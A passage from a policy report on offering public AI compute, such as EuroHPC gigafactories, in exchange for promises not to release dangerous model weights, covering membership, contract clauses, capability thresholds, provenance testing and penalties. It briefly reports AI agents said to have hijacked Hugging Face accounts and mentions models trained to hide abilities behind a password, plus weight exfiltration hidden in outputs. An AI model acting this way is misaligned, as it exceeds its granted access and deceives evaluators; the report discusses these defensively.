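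A developer training a very large model also needs many chips in one place at once. EuroHPC has asked operators to provide undivided blocks of computing for such work, but only on a "best-efforts" basis and by mutual agreement. A holdout that accepted the exchange would want a firmer guarantee, since its commercial plans would depend on when training could start.

Even so, this would be far more than the EU has given AI developers before. The winners of an earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, shared 8 million GPU hours, equal to about 900 chips running nonstop for a year. The public training capacity in phase 1 would be about 45 times larger, before accounting for the better chips.

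### What developers must publish today

The organisers of the Large AI Grand Challenge expected winners either to release their models openly for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A company could therefore keep its weights private if it described what it had learned. CERN's duty to publish might be read as allowing something similar. The non-commercial licence would do little to make a dangerous model safer, because people who intend to misuse a model are unlikely to respect its licence.

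The Frontier AI Grand Challenge goes further by making openness the purpose of the award. Its winner, the EUROPA consortium, gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year to build an open model.

The gigafactory regulation continues this approach by letting the EU use its time at AI factories and gigafactories to give free access to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC would select the projects through an open competition. The resulting models "shall be made widely available" to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. The article that governs gigafactories has no other rule on releasing models, and this one applies only to winners of the competition.

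Ordinary users have no such duty. The same article lists who gets free time but sets no rules on what they must publish or keep private. Researchers with Horizon Europe grants must make their scientific papers freely available, but that obligation comes with the grant and does not cover model weights. A start-up could train a model for free on the EU's share of a gigafactory, then either sell hosted access to the model or put it online for anyone to download.

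Offering computing time in exchange for not releasing weights is less attractive to European developers because an open-weight company that counts as a scale-up can already apply for free computing time without promising anything. EuroHPC would have to either make that free time conditional, which the company would see as a loss, or offer something better to those who accept the condition, such as a guaranteed block of several thousand chips.

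### Public computing in Britain and Switzerland

Other governments also attach purposes to public computing. When the UK announced its AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, in 2023, it promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access. That is a precedent for giving safety research priority on scarce computing, but it does not restrain the companies that publish models.

Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with several partners in January 2024. It aims to share computing and expertise with researchers in countries that have little of either, for projects that serve the UN's development goals. Its purpose is more international than EuroHPC's and closer to the benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues described. Swiss public institutions also favour openness. In 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released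 the weights, training data and code of Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer.

### What a reversal would take

EuroHPC could make part of the change without a new law. The Governing Board already sets the conditions for using the EU's computing time and can write special rules for strategic or security-related projects, so it could require those projects' developers to keep their weights private. The regulation also allows EuroHPC to run the competition for open models but does not require it to.

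The board could not impose the same rule on the states' half. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 governments, including Croatia and Sweden, that have signed the agreement to buy time jointly. A developer that refused EuroHPC's condition could ask its own government for time instead, and a government proud of its national open-weight company would be tempted to agree. The holdout problem would then also arise, on a smaller scale, among the countries making the offer.

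A promise not to release weights would be harder to justify in law if it also covered models trained elsewhere. Conditions on the use of a facility normally concern what happens there, and a company could argue that EuroHPC had no right to regulate the rest of its work. EU governments might answer that they are free to choose whom to subsidise. The regulation does not settle the question, so a court might have to decide it.

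The EU's share of computing time is closed to users based in China, and changing that would take a new Council regulation. But the present regulation provides for an "AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement" between EuroHPC and a non-EU country, which would set out how that country's companies can join consortia and use the sites. Such an agreement could include a promise not to release model weights. It would probably give access to capacity that the foreign companies paid for, since the EU's free time would remain reserved for Europe and its associated countries. The benefit to a Chinese developer would then be permission to buy computing that it could not easily get at home.

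Bidders accept EuroHPC's model contract when they submit their offers, and the framework contracts will run for about six and a half years. If EuroHPC later wanted a rule on weights to cover every customer of a site, it would have to renegotiate with the operator. The expansion gives governments a better opportunity, because the EU has not committed the €4 billion or founded EuroHPC's successor. Governments could write a condition into the successor's founding law and the phase 2 contracts while operators still want the money.

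The political obstacles are probably larger than the legal ones. Governments have presented the gigafactories as a way for Europe to have its own AI, and an open model is an easy result to show voters. Supporters of the exchange might look for a compromise in the phrase "widely available". The definitions the regulation adds don't explain what "open" means, so the EU could conceivably license a model's weights to European authorities, universities and companies without putting them online. That would satisfy a narrow reading of the text, but with thousands of licensees it would be weak protection for a dangerous model.

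Open Future and other advocates of public AI would object to any version of this, probably starting with the use of public money. Public authorities already guarantee part of the income of privately run sites whose biggest customers may be American. If the models trained on the public share were closed as well, taxpayers would get even less for their money. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that people who pool computing are owed the weights. Advocates could add that nobody can withdraw a published model, whereas a hospital or ministry that relies on hosted access depends on whoever runs the service. A European public host would reduce that risk, but users would still need a legal right to continued service.

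Advocates of openness could also object that the new rule would favor companies that already sell only hosted access. Those companies could promise to keep their weights private without changing their business, while open developers would have to change theirs or lose access to the public computers. Public computing would then shift from companies that share their models to companies that don't, which include some of the wealthiest in the world. This is a serious objection to a condition that covers every model. It is much weaker if the condition applies only to models above a dangerous level of capability, because EuroHPC could go on requiring openness below that level.

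They might reply that even this narrower rule is unnecessary, since a project with 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity is unlikely to build anything more dangerous than the models Chinese companies already publish. That is probably true of EUROPA. But if European models stay that far behind, a rule for dangerous models would not restrict their developers. It would restrict them only if a gigafactory produced a frontier model, which is what the EU is building the gigafactories to do.

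## Who would be admitted, and who would decide?

EuroHPC hardly had to choose its members, because EU membership and existing association agreements determined who could take part. The founders of a wider shared facility would have no existing list of eligible members, so they would have to decide whether members are states, companies or both, what an applicant must show to get in, how to divide votes, when to suspend or expel a member, and whether a government is responsible for the companies on its territory.

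An agreement would have to distinguish members, who own the facility and set its rules, from recipients, who get time on its chips. Most plans for an international laboratory are about members, but the exchange depends more on recipients, because they are the ones who could release a model's weights.

### States, companies or both

CERN's members are states. Petropoulos and colleagues would do the same for a European AI laboratory, with a board of political representatives and only an advisory role for companies. They argue that AI is becoming so political that a board designed to look neutral would encourage governments to exert influence unofficially. Forethought would let companies buy equity and collect profits, but only governments would vote.

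A good reason to deny companies a vote is that members would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, so a company would be judging its own products. A government might still defend a company from its own country, but it would also hear from its security services, hospitals and banks, which would suffer if attackers used a published model.

Whether a government should answer for its companies is harder to settle. Forethought's training limit binds member governments, so a government that let a company exceed it would be in breach. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead judge companies one by one. The laboratory could turn away a company, even one from a full member country, if the company had worrying ties to a government that members did not trust or appeared on a European sanctions list.

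If the facility punishes only the company that releases weights, the company's government has little reason to prevent a release, and the company could sign through one subsidiary and publish through another. If it punishes the whole country, universities lose computing because of a decision they had no part in, and the other members may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty. A workable compromise might be for both the company and its government to sign. The company would promise not to release the weights, on behalf of everything it controls, and the government would promise to pass and enforce a law against the release. The whole country would then lose access only if its government failed to act.

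### Admission and votes

| | CERN | Petropoulos and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | States | Trusted states, as full or partial members | Nine founding states; other states and companies by buying equity |
| Votes | One per member state | Full members only, partly weighted by investment | By equity, with 52% for the United States and none for companies |
| Special majorities | Unanimity to admit a state | Weighted supermajority for major decisions | Two-thirds for major decisions |
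| Response to a breach | Two-thirds of all members can end a state's membership | Suspended votes, restricted access, then expulsion | Enforcement by two-thirds; loss of AI-related trade for countries not in good standing |

CERN's convention makes it difficult to join but treats all members equally. CERN also has associate members and observers with fewer rights. Petropoulos and colleagues propose copying these tiers for security reasons. Full members would get votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud access to models and non-sensitive research. Both would pay, full members substantially more, and both might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. An existing member would "champion" each applicant and handle the early talks, an idea borrowed from a digital trade agreement that Singapore belongs to.

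Under their plan, a decision to expand might need a supermajority of the full members and also of the founders, which would let the founders protect the laboratory's original purpose as membership grew. A rule on weights in the founding agreement would have the same protection. If the founders left it out, later members would need their support to add it.

The two-thirds voting rule in Forethought's plan might not stop the United States from making major decisions alone. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%, with 10% reserved for all countries in good standing. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The founders' combined 67% would be just enough for a major decision if every share carried a vote, but companies' shares carry none. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the US share of the vote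 would rise to 67.5% (52 out of 77), enough to release weights without any other country's agreement. The plan's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

In either version the United States could block any major decision, because the other members could not reach two-thirds without it. Forethought counts enforcement as a major decision, so members could not penalise the United States, or a country it chose to protect, unless the treaty barred an accused state and its allies from voting. Forethought accepts American dominance to get the United States to join, which may well be realistic. But a Chinese company deciding whether to give up its releases would notice that the United States, home to its main competitors, could veto any penalty for breaking the same rule.

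### Suspension and expulsion

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that existing international institutions often lack good procedures for disciplining members, and cite Russia's veto at the UN as the obvious example. They propose starting with suspended voting rights and restricted access to sensitive technology, and expelling members only for serious breaches, such as unauthorised technology transfer or deliberate obstruction of the laboratory's mission.

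A rule against unauthorised transfer would cover a member that leaked the laboratory's own weights. It would not clearly cover a company that trained a model elsewhere and released the weights, because nothing would have left the laboratory. If the facility also wanted members to promise not to release models trained elsewhere, it would have to list such releases as a separate ground for losing access.

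CERN's break with Russia shows how a laboratory can end a relationship without expelling anyone. Russia was an observer rather than a member, and CERN's Council suspended that status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The Council later decided to let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. The decision applied to Russian institutes, so Russian physicists employed elsewhere could continue their work.

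A shared computing facility could use the same method by granting access for two or three years at a time. Letting an agreement lapse takes less political effort than expelling a member, and a developer that expected to reapply would have a reason to keep its promise. But CERN ended its cooperation because of a war, not because Russian physicists had broken the laboratory's rules. A Chinese developer might reasonably value the offer less if a crisis over Taiwan could end its access even when it had kept every promise, since it would be giving up its releases now for computing it could lose for unrelated reasons. The founders could agree to end access only for breaches of the agreement, but governments rarely want to accept such limits when dealing with a rival.

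### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two groupings created since late 2025 show how governments choose partners in AI. Pax Silica, the American one, selects countries for what they add to the supply chain, while the Chinese one is open to any state. Neither asks its members to keep model weights private.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) lists what each country contributes. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and money to invest. In return, signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)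 describes the members as "trusted allies and partners". Estonia signed as an observer the same day (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026), so this grouping also has tiers.

Tiered access can cause resentment. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later dropped, sorted countries into three levels of access to AI computing. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were in the second level and objected to the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. Partial members of a shared laboratory would have a similar complaint.

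Joining Pax Silica committed the EU to little. The Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding (Newswav, *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*). Even so, France and several other governments asked beforehand whether it could limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment screening. *Binding Without Debating* (2026), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, criticised the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. An agreement that stopped European companies from publishing their models would be binding, and it would probably face much harder questions from the same governments and a demand for a vote in Parliament.

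China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and that the organisation had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

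A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists the first 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Most members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC leaves open whether they will shape the organisation or adopt Chinese standards.

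WAICO can admit almost any country because it demands so little of its members. Its priorities include training, joint research and building open-source ecosystems together. 孙 and 周 (2026) report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. A government that can get training and Chinese models on those terms has less reason to join a shared computing facility whose main condition is not releasing model weights.

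The two groupings overlap slightly. Kazakhstan belongs to both, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). It also quotes the Commission's spokesman as saying that the EU had received no formal invitation to WAICO by 23 October. Kazakhstan would be a useful test case for a laboratory that screens companies for ties to distrusted governments. If the laboratory counted WAICO membership as such a tie, it would exclude companies from 38 countries, many of them poorer states that benefit sharing is meant to reach.

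### Three applicants

Entry tests based on trust, alliance or shared values work as intended to keep sensitive technology away from rivals, but they select the wrong applicants for an exchange meant to prevent the release of model weights. They leave out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models and admit many countries with no developer able to release one.

Mistral would easily qualify for admission, because France would be a founding member under the European plan and nobody would question the company's ties. But its nationality doesn't indicate whether it will publish its next model. If it published a dangerous one, the members would have to decide whether to penalise France. They would probably do nothing, since France would be one of the facility's main funders and its vote would be weighted accordingly. A contract with Mistral itself would work better, because the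 facility could end it without a vote among governments. Even then, losing access would be only a modest threat, because Mistral can already train large models without a shared facility. It used 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres to train the public preview of its Large 4 model.

Kenya is a middle-income country with no frontier developer. It could become a partial member of the European laboratory if it paid a contribution and met the standards on values, and it would receive hosted models and some research partnerships. Under Forethought's plan, it could be in good standing without paying. The plan divides half of the reserved 10% of equity equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, Kenya would get about 0.03% of the equity from the equal half and a similar amount from the other. It would have no seat on the board,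 which is limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Kenya does have a seat in WAICO, China's organisation. At its launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Kenya's promise not to release weights would change nothing today, because no company there could break it. It might matter later, because training costs keep falling and a foreign company that could not publish weights at home might set up a subsidiary in a country without rules. Promises from many small states would close off that option in advance. Hosted access would also partly compensate Kenya, whose hospitals and start-ups can now download capable models for free but would lose future ones. Hosting a model for a small country takes far less computing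 than training one, so this part of the exchange would need relatively little capacity. It should still come out of a separate budget, because reserving chips for countries that cannot release a model leaves fewer to offer companies that can.

The most important applicant would be a Chinese laboratory such as DeepSeek, which would also have the most difficulty getting in. If the founders copied CERN's unanimity rule, any one of them could keep China out. Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies from outside the membership join specific programmes under strict security, but a company would probably not stop releasing the weights of its main models to join a research partnership. Forethought's plan is the most open, since it invites China to join and requires a two-thirds vote to reject a willing applicant. In return for frontier chips, China would have to accept a limit on training outside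 the project, and it could buy at most 23% of the equity. DeepSeek could not easily join without its government, because the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion, although the plan's main text invites any company that buys equity.

The founders could avoid the membership question by treating the laboratory only as a recipient of computing. It would sign a contract for a fixed amount of remote computing, which it would lose if it published a model covered by the promise. It would have no vote and no access to other users' work. China would not need to be a member, and the members would not need to trust the Chinese government with anything except the use of some chips.

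This arrangement would still need the consent of the American and Chinese governments. Washington would have to accept that a Chinese company could train remotely on the American chips that its export controls are meant to keep from Chinese laboratories. The company would have to train its most valuable model on machines that foreign governments control and might inspect. Beijing would have to allow this soon after founding an organisation that promotes open-source cooperation. None of these objections is absolute, but a European facility could not overcome them by changing its admission rules.

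### Could the United States and China agree?

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the American and Chinese governments. They wrote in June 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and their teams had agreed to further talks on AI. American media had reported that non-state groups' misuse of open-source tools was on the agenda.

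Their main argument is about trust. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so each country can check the other's models without inspectors or special access. They also argue that the US and China share interests, since both governments officially promote open models and a serious incident would provoke a public backlash in both countries. Published models cross borders easily. Hugging Face, the largest Western site for downloading models, is banned in China, yet Chinese companies account for 41% of the models downloaded from it. Regulators have begun to look at the risks. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's.

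The argument about trust is much weaker for the exchange, because outsiders can test an open-weight model only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. Testing would reveal that a developer had broken its promise, which might deter others, but it could not prevent the release. The exchange also has a different goal from Loke and Casper, who want common safety standards so that open models can continue to thrive. It would ask developers to stop publishing the most capable models. The two goals are compatible only if the standards include a level of capability above which nobody should publish.

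Strategic rivalry could get in the way of an agreement. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about losing influence over the open models that the world uses. Either side could misuse safety standards to hold back the other's companies. An offer of computing would address this Chinese motive, since a laboratory with access to enough good chips would have less need to get around the controls. But it would also give China some of what Washington is trying to withhold. American officials would have to believe that limiting Chinese releases was worth more to them than the part of their technological lead they would be giving up.

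Loke and Casper recommend starting with a technical working group that would share concerns and could later develop joint standards, including possible "red lines" for closed and open models. This would be far easier to set up than a jointly owned facility because it would need no treaty, voting shares or chips. If the group agreed on which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish, any shared facility could write that threshold into its contracts with users. A Chinese developer would then be accepting a limit that its own government had helped to set, rather than one chosen by an alliance that had excluded China.

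## How could a promise not to release weights be written and checked?

Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed on which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish, a contract with developers would still have to define which models it covers, when the duty to withhold weights begins and ends, and who is responsible for a leak. A strict version of any of these terms would drive away the developers whose signatures matter most, but a loose version would let them sign and still publish.

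### Which models the promise covers

A promise that covers only models trained at the facility would be hard to define, because developers build models in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer did one of those stages at home and the other at the facility, the promise would have to specify whether it covers the finished model. The developer could also train a model at home on the answers of a facility model, a method called distillation.

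A promise that covers everything the developer builds avoids these disputes because it applies wherever each stage took place. Only a promise this broad would cover the models that holdouts train at home, but the facility's staff would not see that training.

"Release" needs a definition too. A developer might license its weights to three cloud companies or to a thousand universities. Neither is publication, but among a thousand holders one careless administrator is enough. The clause could read:

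> The recipient will not give the weights of a covered model to anyone who has not accepted the same duties. A model is covered if it is above the threshold and the recipient, or a company it controls, has trained or adapted it in any location.

### The threshold

The simplest threshold is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows before training starts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield explains that governments use computing as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after training or deployment. In 2024 he described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard. But the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so a fixed threshold would miss more dangerous models each year. Distillation makes this worse. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report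 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that it may produce very capable models from less data and that testers may struggle to detect it.

A threshold based on measured capability addresses the danger directly, but someone has to test the model. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, did this for Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the testers had 11 days to finish before publication. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models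 by a wide margin*.

That gap is wide enough for a contract to set a threshold within it, but the measurement was rough. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and that they based their overall estimate on ExploitBench alone.

Test scores also show only the minimum a model can do. Harack and colleagues point out that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password. A contract should therefore set its threshold some way below the level that the members fear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar buffer for a hypothetical US government project, whose staff would have to report a capability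 well before it became a reason to stop.

The contract could instead set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example by banning the publication of any model less than a year behind the best closed one. Software makers would then have a year to use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers could download anything similar. By the British estimate, the leading open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so this rule would delay all of them. Its main fault is that it sets no absolute limit, so if closed models improved quickly enough, it could allow the release of an extremely dangerous model. Developers would also need to know how good their rivals' unreleased models were.

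Computing and capability work best together. The amount of computing can decide which models need a test, and the test can decide whether the developer may publish:

> Before releasing the weights of a new or updated model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the recipient will give independent testers 60 days to examine it. If the model reaches the agreed level in any listed capability, the recipient will not release the weights.

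### Is partial restraint enough?

Moonshot has already shown some restraint without a contract. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 12 days after the announcement, which would again have left outside testers very little time.

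The two versions presumably took about the same amount of computing to train, so a computing threshold would have treated them alike. A capability threshold would reward the cuts only if it fell between 81% and 90.5%. With a threshold of 50%, Moonshot would have had to remove much more or keep the weights private.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to restore the missing skills with further training. Harack and colleagues doubt that governments could do much to limit the supply of dangerous training material on the open internet. The testers should therefore try to restore the skills themselves, and apply the threshold to the retrained model's score. If a few days of extra training brought Kimi K3.1 Pro back to 90%, its original score of 81% would be a poor measure of the risk of publishing its weights.

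Cutting dangerous material is still worth encouraging for models below the threshold, which the developer may publish anyway, but it doesn't replace a promise to keep the weights of stronger models private.

### When the promise ends

Developers will ask why they should hold back a model when the public can already download an equally dangerous one. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. If the promise stopped covering models that scored no higher than that, Moonshot could still have released Kimi K3.1 Pro with its cuts, which brought it just below V4.1-Flash, but not the uncut version.

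The drawback is that a single holdout could end the promise for everyone by publishing a stronger model, because every signatory could then publish up to the same level. A promise with no expiry would avoid this, but signatories would lose customers to the holdout without making anyone safer, and few developers would sign. Requiring signatories to wait before matching the holdout is a reasonable compromise, because it gives software makers some time to prepare before several other dangerous models appear.

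The comparison also has to cover each capability separately, because a public model that matches a private one at hacking may be much less useful for making pathogens. The promise must outlast the computing grant, or a developer could wait for its two or three years of access to end and then release the weights.

> The duty ends for a model 90 days after the testers confirm that the public can download models that equal it in every listed capability. It does not end when the recipient's access to the facility ends.

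### Who released it?

Harack and colleagues explain that states find it easy to prove that something exists but hard to prove that it doesn't, which is why a ban on secret training would need so much inspection. A promise not to publish weights mostly avoids this problem because publication is easy to see, although a private sale to one buyer could go unnoticed.

Assigning blame is harder. Suppose a new Hugging Face account posts what appear to be a covered model's weights. The developer may have posted them, or an employee may have acted alone. A thief may have taken them, perhaps from a company licensed to run the model. Or they may belong to a different model, which a rival trained on the original's answers.

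Testers can usually establish whether the published weights came from the developer's model. If the files are identical, a simple comparison is enough. If someone has altered them, testers can use the method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which looks for patterns that training leaves in the weights. In experiments it distinguished retrained, compressed or trimmed copies from models trained independently or by distillation. The facility would need the original weights for this comparison, or at least a fingerprint the developer had registered in advance.

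The result is evidence but does not amount to proof. *Training Leaves Traces* cautions that a high score alone is not enough to establish wrongdoing, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most such methods lack rigorous statistical guarantees. Testing is even weaker when a suspect model is available only as a hosted service. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text answers, but the test assumes that nobody has modified the model to evade it.

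Detecting distillation requires other methods because the new model has its own weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that fingerprints taken from weights are typically weak against distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that identifying the source from the suspect model alone is very difficult. Its method identified the source almost perfectly when there was only one and an earlier version of the suspect model was available for comparison.

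A developer can also prepare by building a watermark into its model, a statistical preference for certain words that readers don't notice. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether the watermark survives distillation by having two watermarked models write 40,000 passages each and training a separate model on each set. The detector flagged about 80% of the texts written by the newly trained models, and only about 1% of texts from comparison models trained on the output of unmarked models. With rates that far apart, a few dozen texts would leave little doubt about whether a model had been trained on a watermarked model's output.

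Accusations of copying are already common. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed the American models at hacking. If a rival distils a covered model and publishes the copy, the public may get much of the same capability without the developer breaking its promise. The contract could at most require the developer to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

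None of these methods identifies the person who uploaded the files. An account name is poor evidence, since OpenAI's AI agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Insiders are a risk at every developer. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet had security good enough to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A developer that published its weights on purpose could therefore plausibly claim that someone had stolen them.

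If the contract punished only deliberate release, nearly every breach would come with this excuse. If it punished every leak equally, a hostile state could steal a developer's weights and publish them to get it thrown out. Careful developers might also refuse to sign, since they could lose everything through someone else's crime. A better rule would make the developer responsible in every case but adjust the penalty:

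> The recipient is responsible for any release of a covered model's weights, whatever the cause. The penalty is lower if an inspection in the previous year found that the recipient met the agreed security standard, and if the recipient reported the release within 24 hours of discovering it.

Belfield similarly suggests that sanctions for unauthorised training runs should depend on culpability. The developer would have to accept regular security inspections, but the facility would no longer have to prove anyone's intentions.

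### Where the weights are kept

How much the facility has to rely on penalties depends on who holds the weights.

| Where the weights are | What the facility can prevent | What it can only detect | What the developer must expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the facility | Anyone copying out the weights file | Weights hidden in ordinary output; distillation | Training code and data, unless the chips shield them from the operator |
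| With licensed holders | Transfer to a holder that fails inspection | Copying or leaks by an approved holder | The weights, to each holder; security records, to inspectors |
| With the developer | Nothing directly | Publication, once it has happened | The model, for testing; chips and training records too, if members want to check for undeclared models |

The facility has the most control if the developer both trains and runs the model there. Harack and colleagues describe a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the other side noticing. In one version, equipment at the boundary encrypts every outgoing file with two keys, one held by the developer and one by the facility. Either side could copy the file but would need the other's consent to read it, so an employee on one side could not publish the model alone.

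The perimeter isn't perfect, because a model that serves customers has to send out answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the machines running a model and hides pieces of the weights in its normal responses. Its defence checks whether the model could legitimately have produced the responses. The paper tests it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion, about a hundred times as many as the largest of these. But a larger model also takes longer to smuggle out. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 3 terabytes, which would take about 35 days to send over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, even if the connection carried nothing else.

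In return, the developer has to bring its training methods and data to machines that other people operate. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the operator while the chip works on it. Harack and colleagues think the host could use such features to show that it is not stealing from the developers who use its machines. A Chinese company might still doubt this if the chips were American. The developer would also risk its business, because if it lost access, it would lose the model and the customers who use it. The penalty for a breach would therefore be severe, but this also gives a developer a good reason to keep its best models elsewhere.

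If the facility lets licensed holders run copies, developers can reach more customers and no single host can cut them off. Harack and colleagues describe controlling such copies by keeping them in a few locations, each with strict physical controls or its own digital perimeter. The receiving country would have to control staff and data centres as well. They also describe possible hardware that would record every model a chip has loaded, but nobody has shown how to secure such a record fully, and it would not cover chips outside the scheme. The facility could mark each holder's copy slightly differently so that it could trace a leak to its source, though two holders who compared copies might find and remove the marks.

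When the developer keeps its weights on its own machines, the facility can only watch for publication and respond. Checking for undeclared models would take much more. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from the developer's declared chips and accounting for what they did. The more of its computing a developer can account for, the less it could have used for anything secret. Its machines could issue cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a record of the data they handled without revealing it. Inspectors could later check the data against the codes in a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing this way today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) also finds that the technology still needs significant progress. *Mechanisms to Verify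 International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, but an AI company may prefer giving up the facility's computing to having inspectors in its data centre.

Most of that machinery is probably unnecessary for this exchange, because a developer that trains a dangerous model in secret and never releases it has kept its promise. The facility needs a registered fingerprint of each large model, a test before any release, and some way to respond to a breach. This is much less intrusive than a training ban, but it leaves the holdouts' most important models under the arrangement that lets the facility prevent the least.

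### Penalties

The operators could stop a developer's computing time within minutes of a breach. The threat of a cutoff is weak near the end of a grant, when the developer has used most of its promised time. The facility could hold back part of the computing time until later years, or make each renewal depend on the developer's record. But the threat works only while the developer wants more time on the facility's chips, and whether the value of that time outweighs the gain from releasing weights depends on the developer's business.

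A deposit would give a developer a reason to keep its promise even after it no longer needed the facility. Before receiving computing time, the developer would place money with a neutral bank and get it back in stages as its duty not to release each model's weights expired. If it released a covered model's weights, it would lose the money still held. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a well-funded company, and a start-up might be unable to pay it. Members could let a start-up's government guarantee the deposit, which would also give that government a reason to watch the company.

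Expulsion applies more to member states than to companies, and members would find it harder to agree on. Belfield's plan would broaden the same threat by letting governments stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating the most advanced chips. That would hurt a developer with its own data centres much more than losing time on a shared machine, but only governments that control the chip supply could do it.

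None of these penalties would undo a release. A court or a hosting site can take down a download page, but people who have already copied the weights can keep running and sharing them. A fast takedown might still reduce the number of copies, so the contract should require the developer to request one immediately. It should also require the developer to tell security agencies what the model can do, so that they can warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

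The notice period may therefore be more useful than any of the penalties. If a developer has to submit a model 60 days before publishing it, the members learn of a planned release while they can still object, offer more computing or ask the developer's government to step in. A developer could still publish without notice, but it would immediately be in breach, whatever the tests later found.

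## When would a developer gain by accepting?

A developer offered such a contract will compare it with signing nothing and publishing its models as before. None of the plans described so far includes that comparison in monetary terms. The simplified model below illustrates how to make it, using real chip rental prices but invented figures for individual developers.

### The acceptance condition

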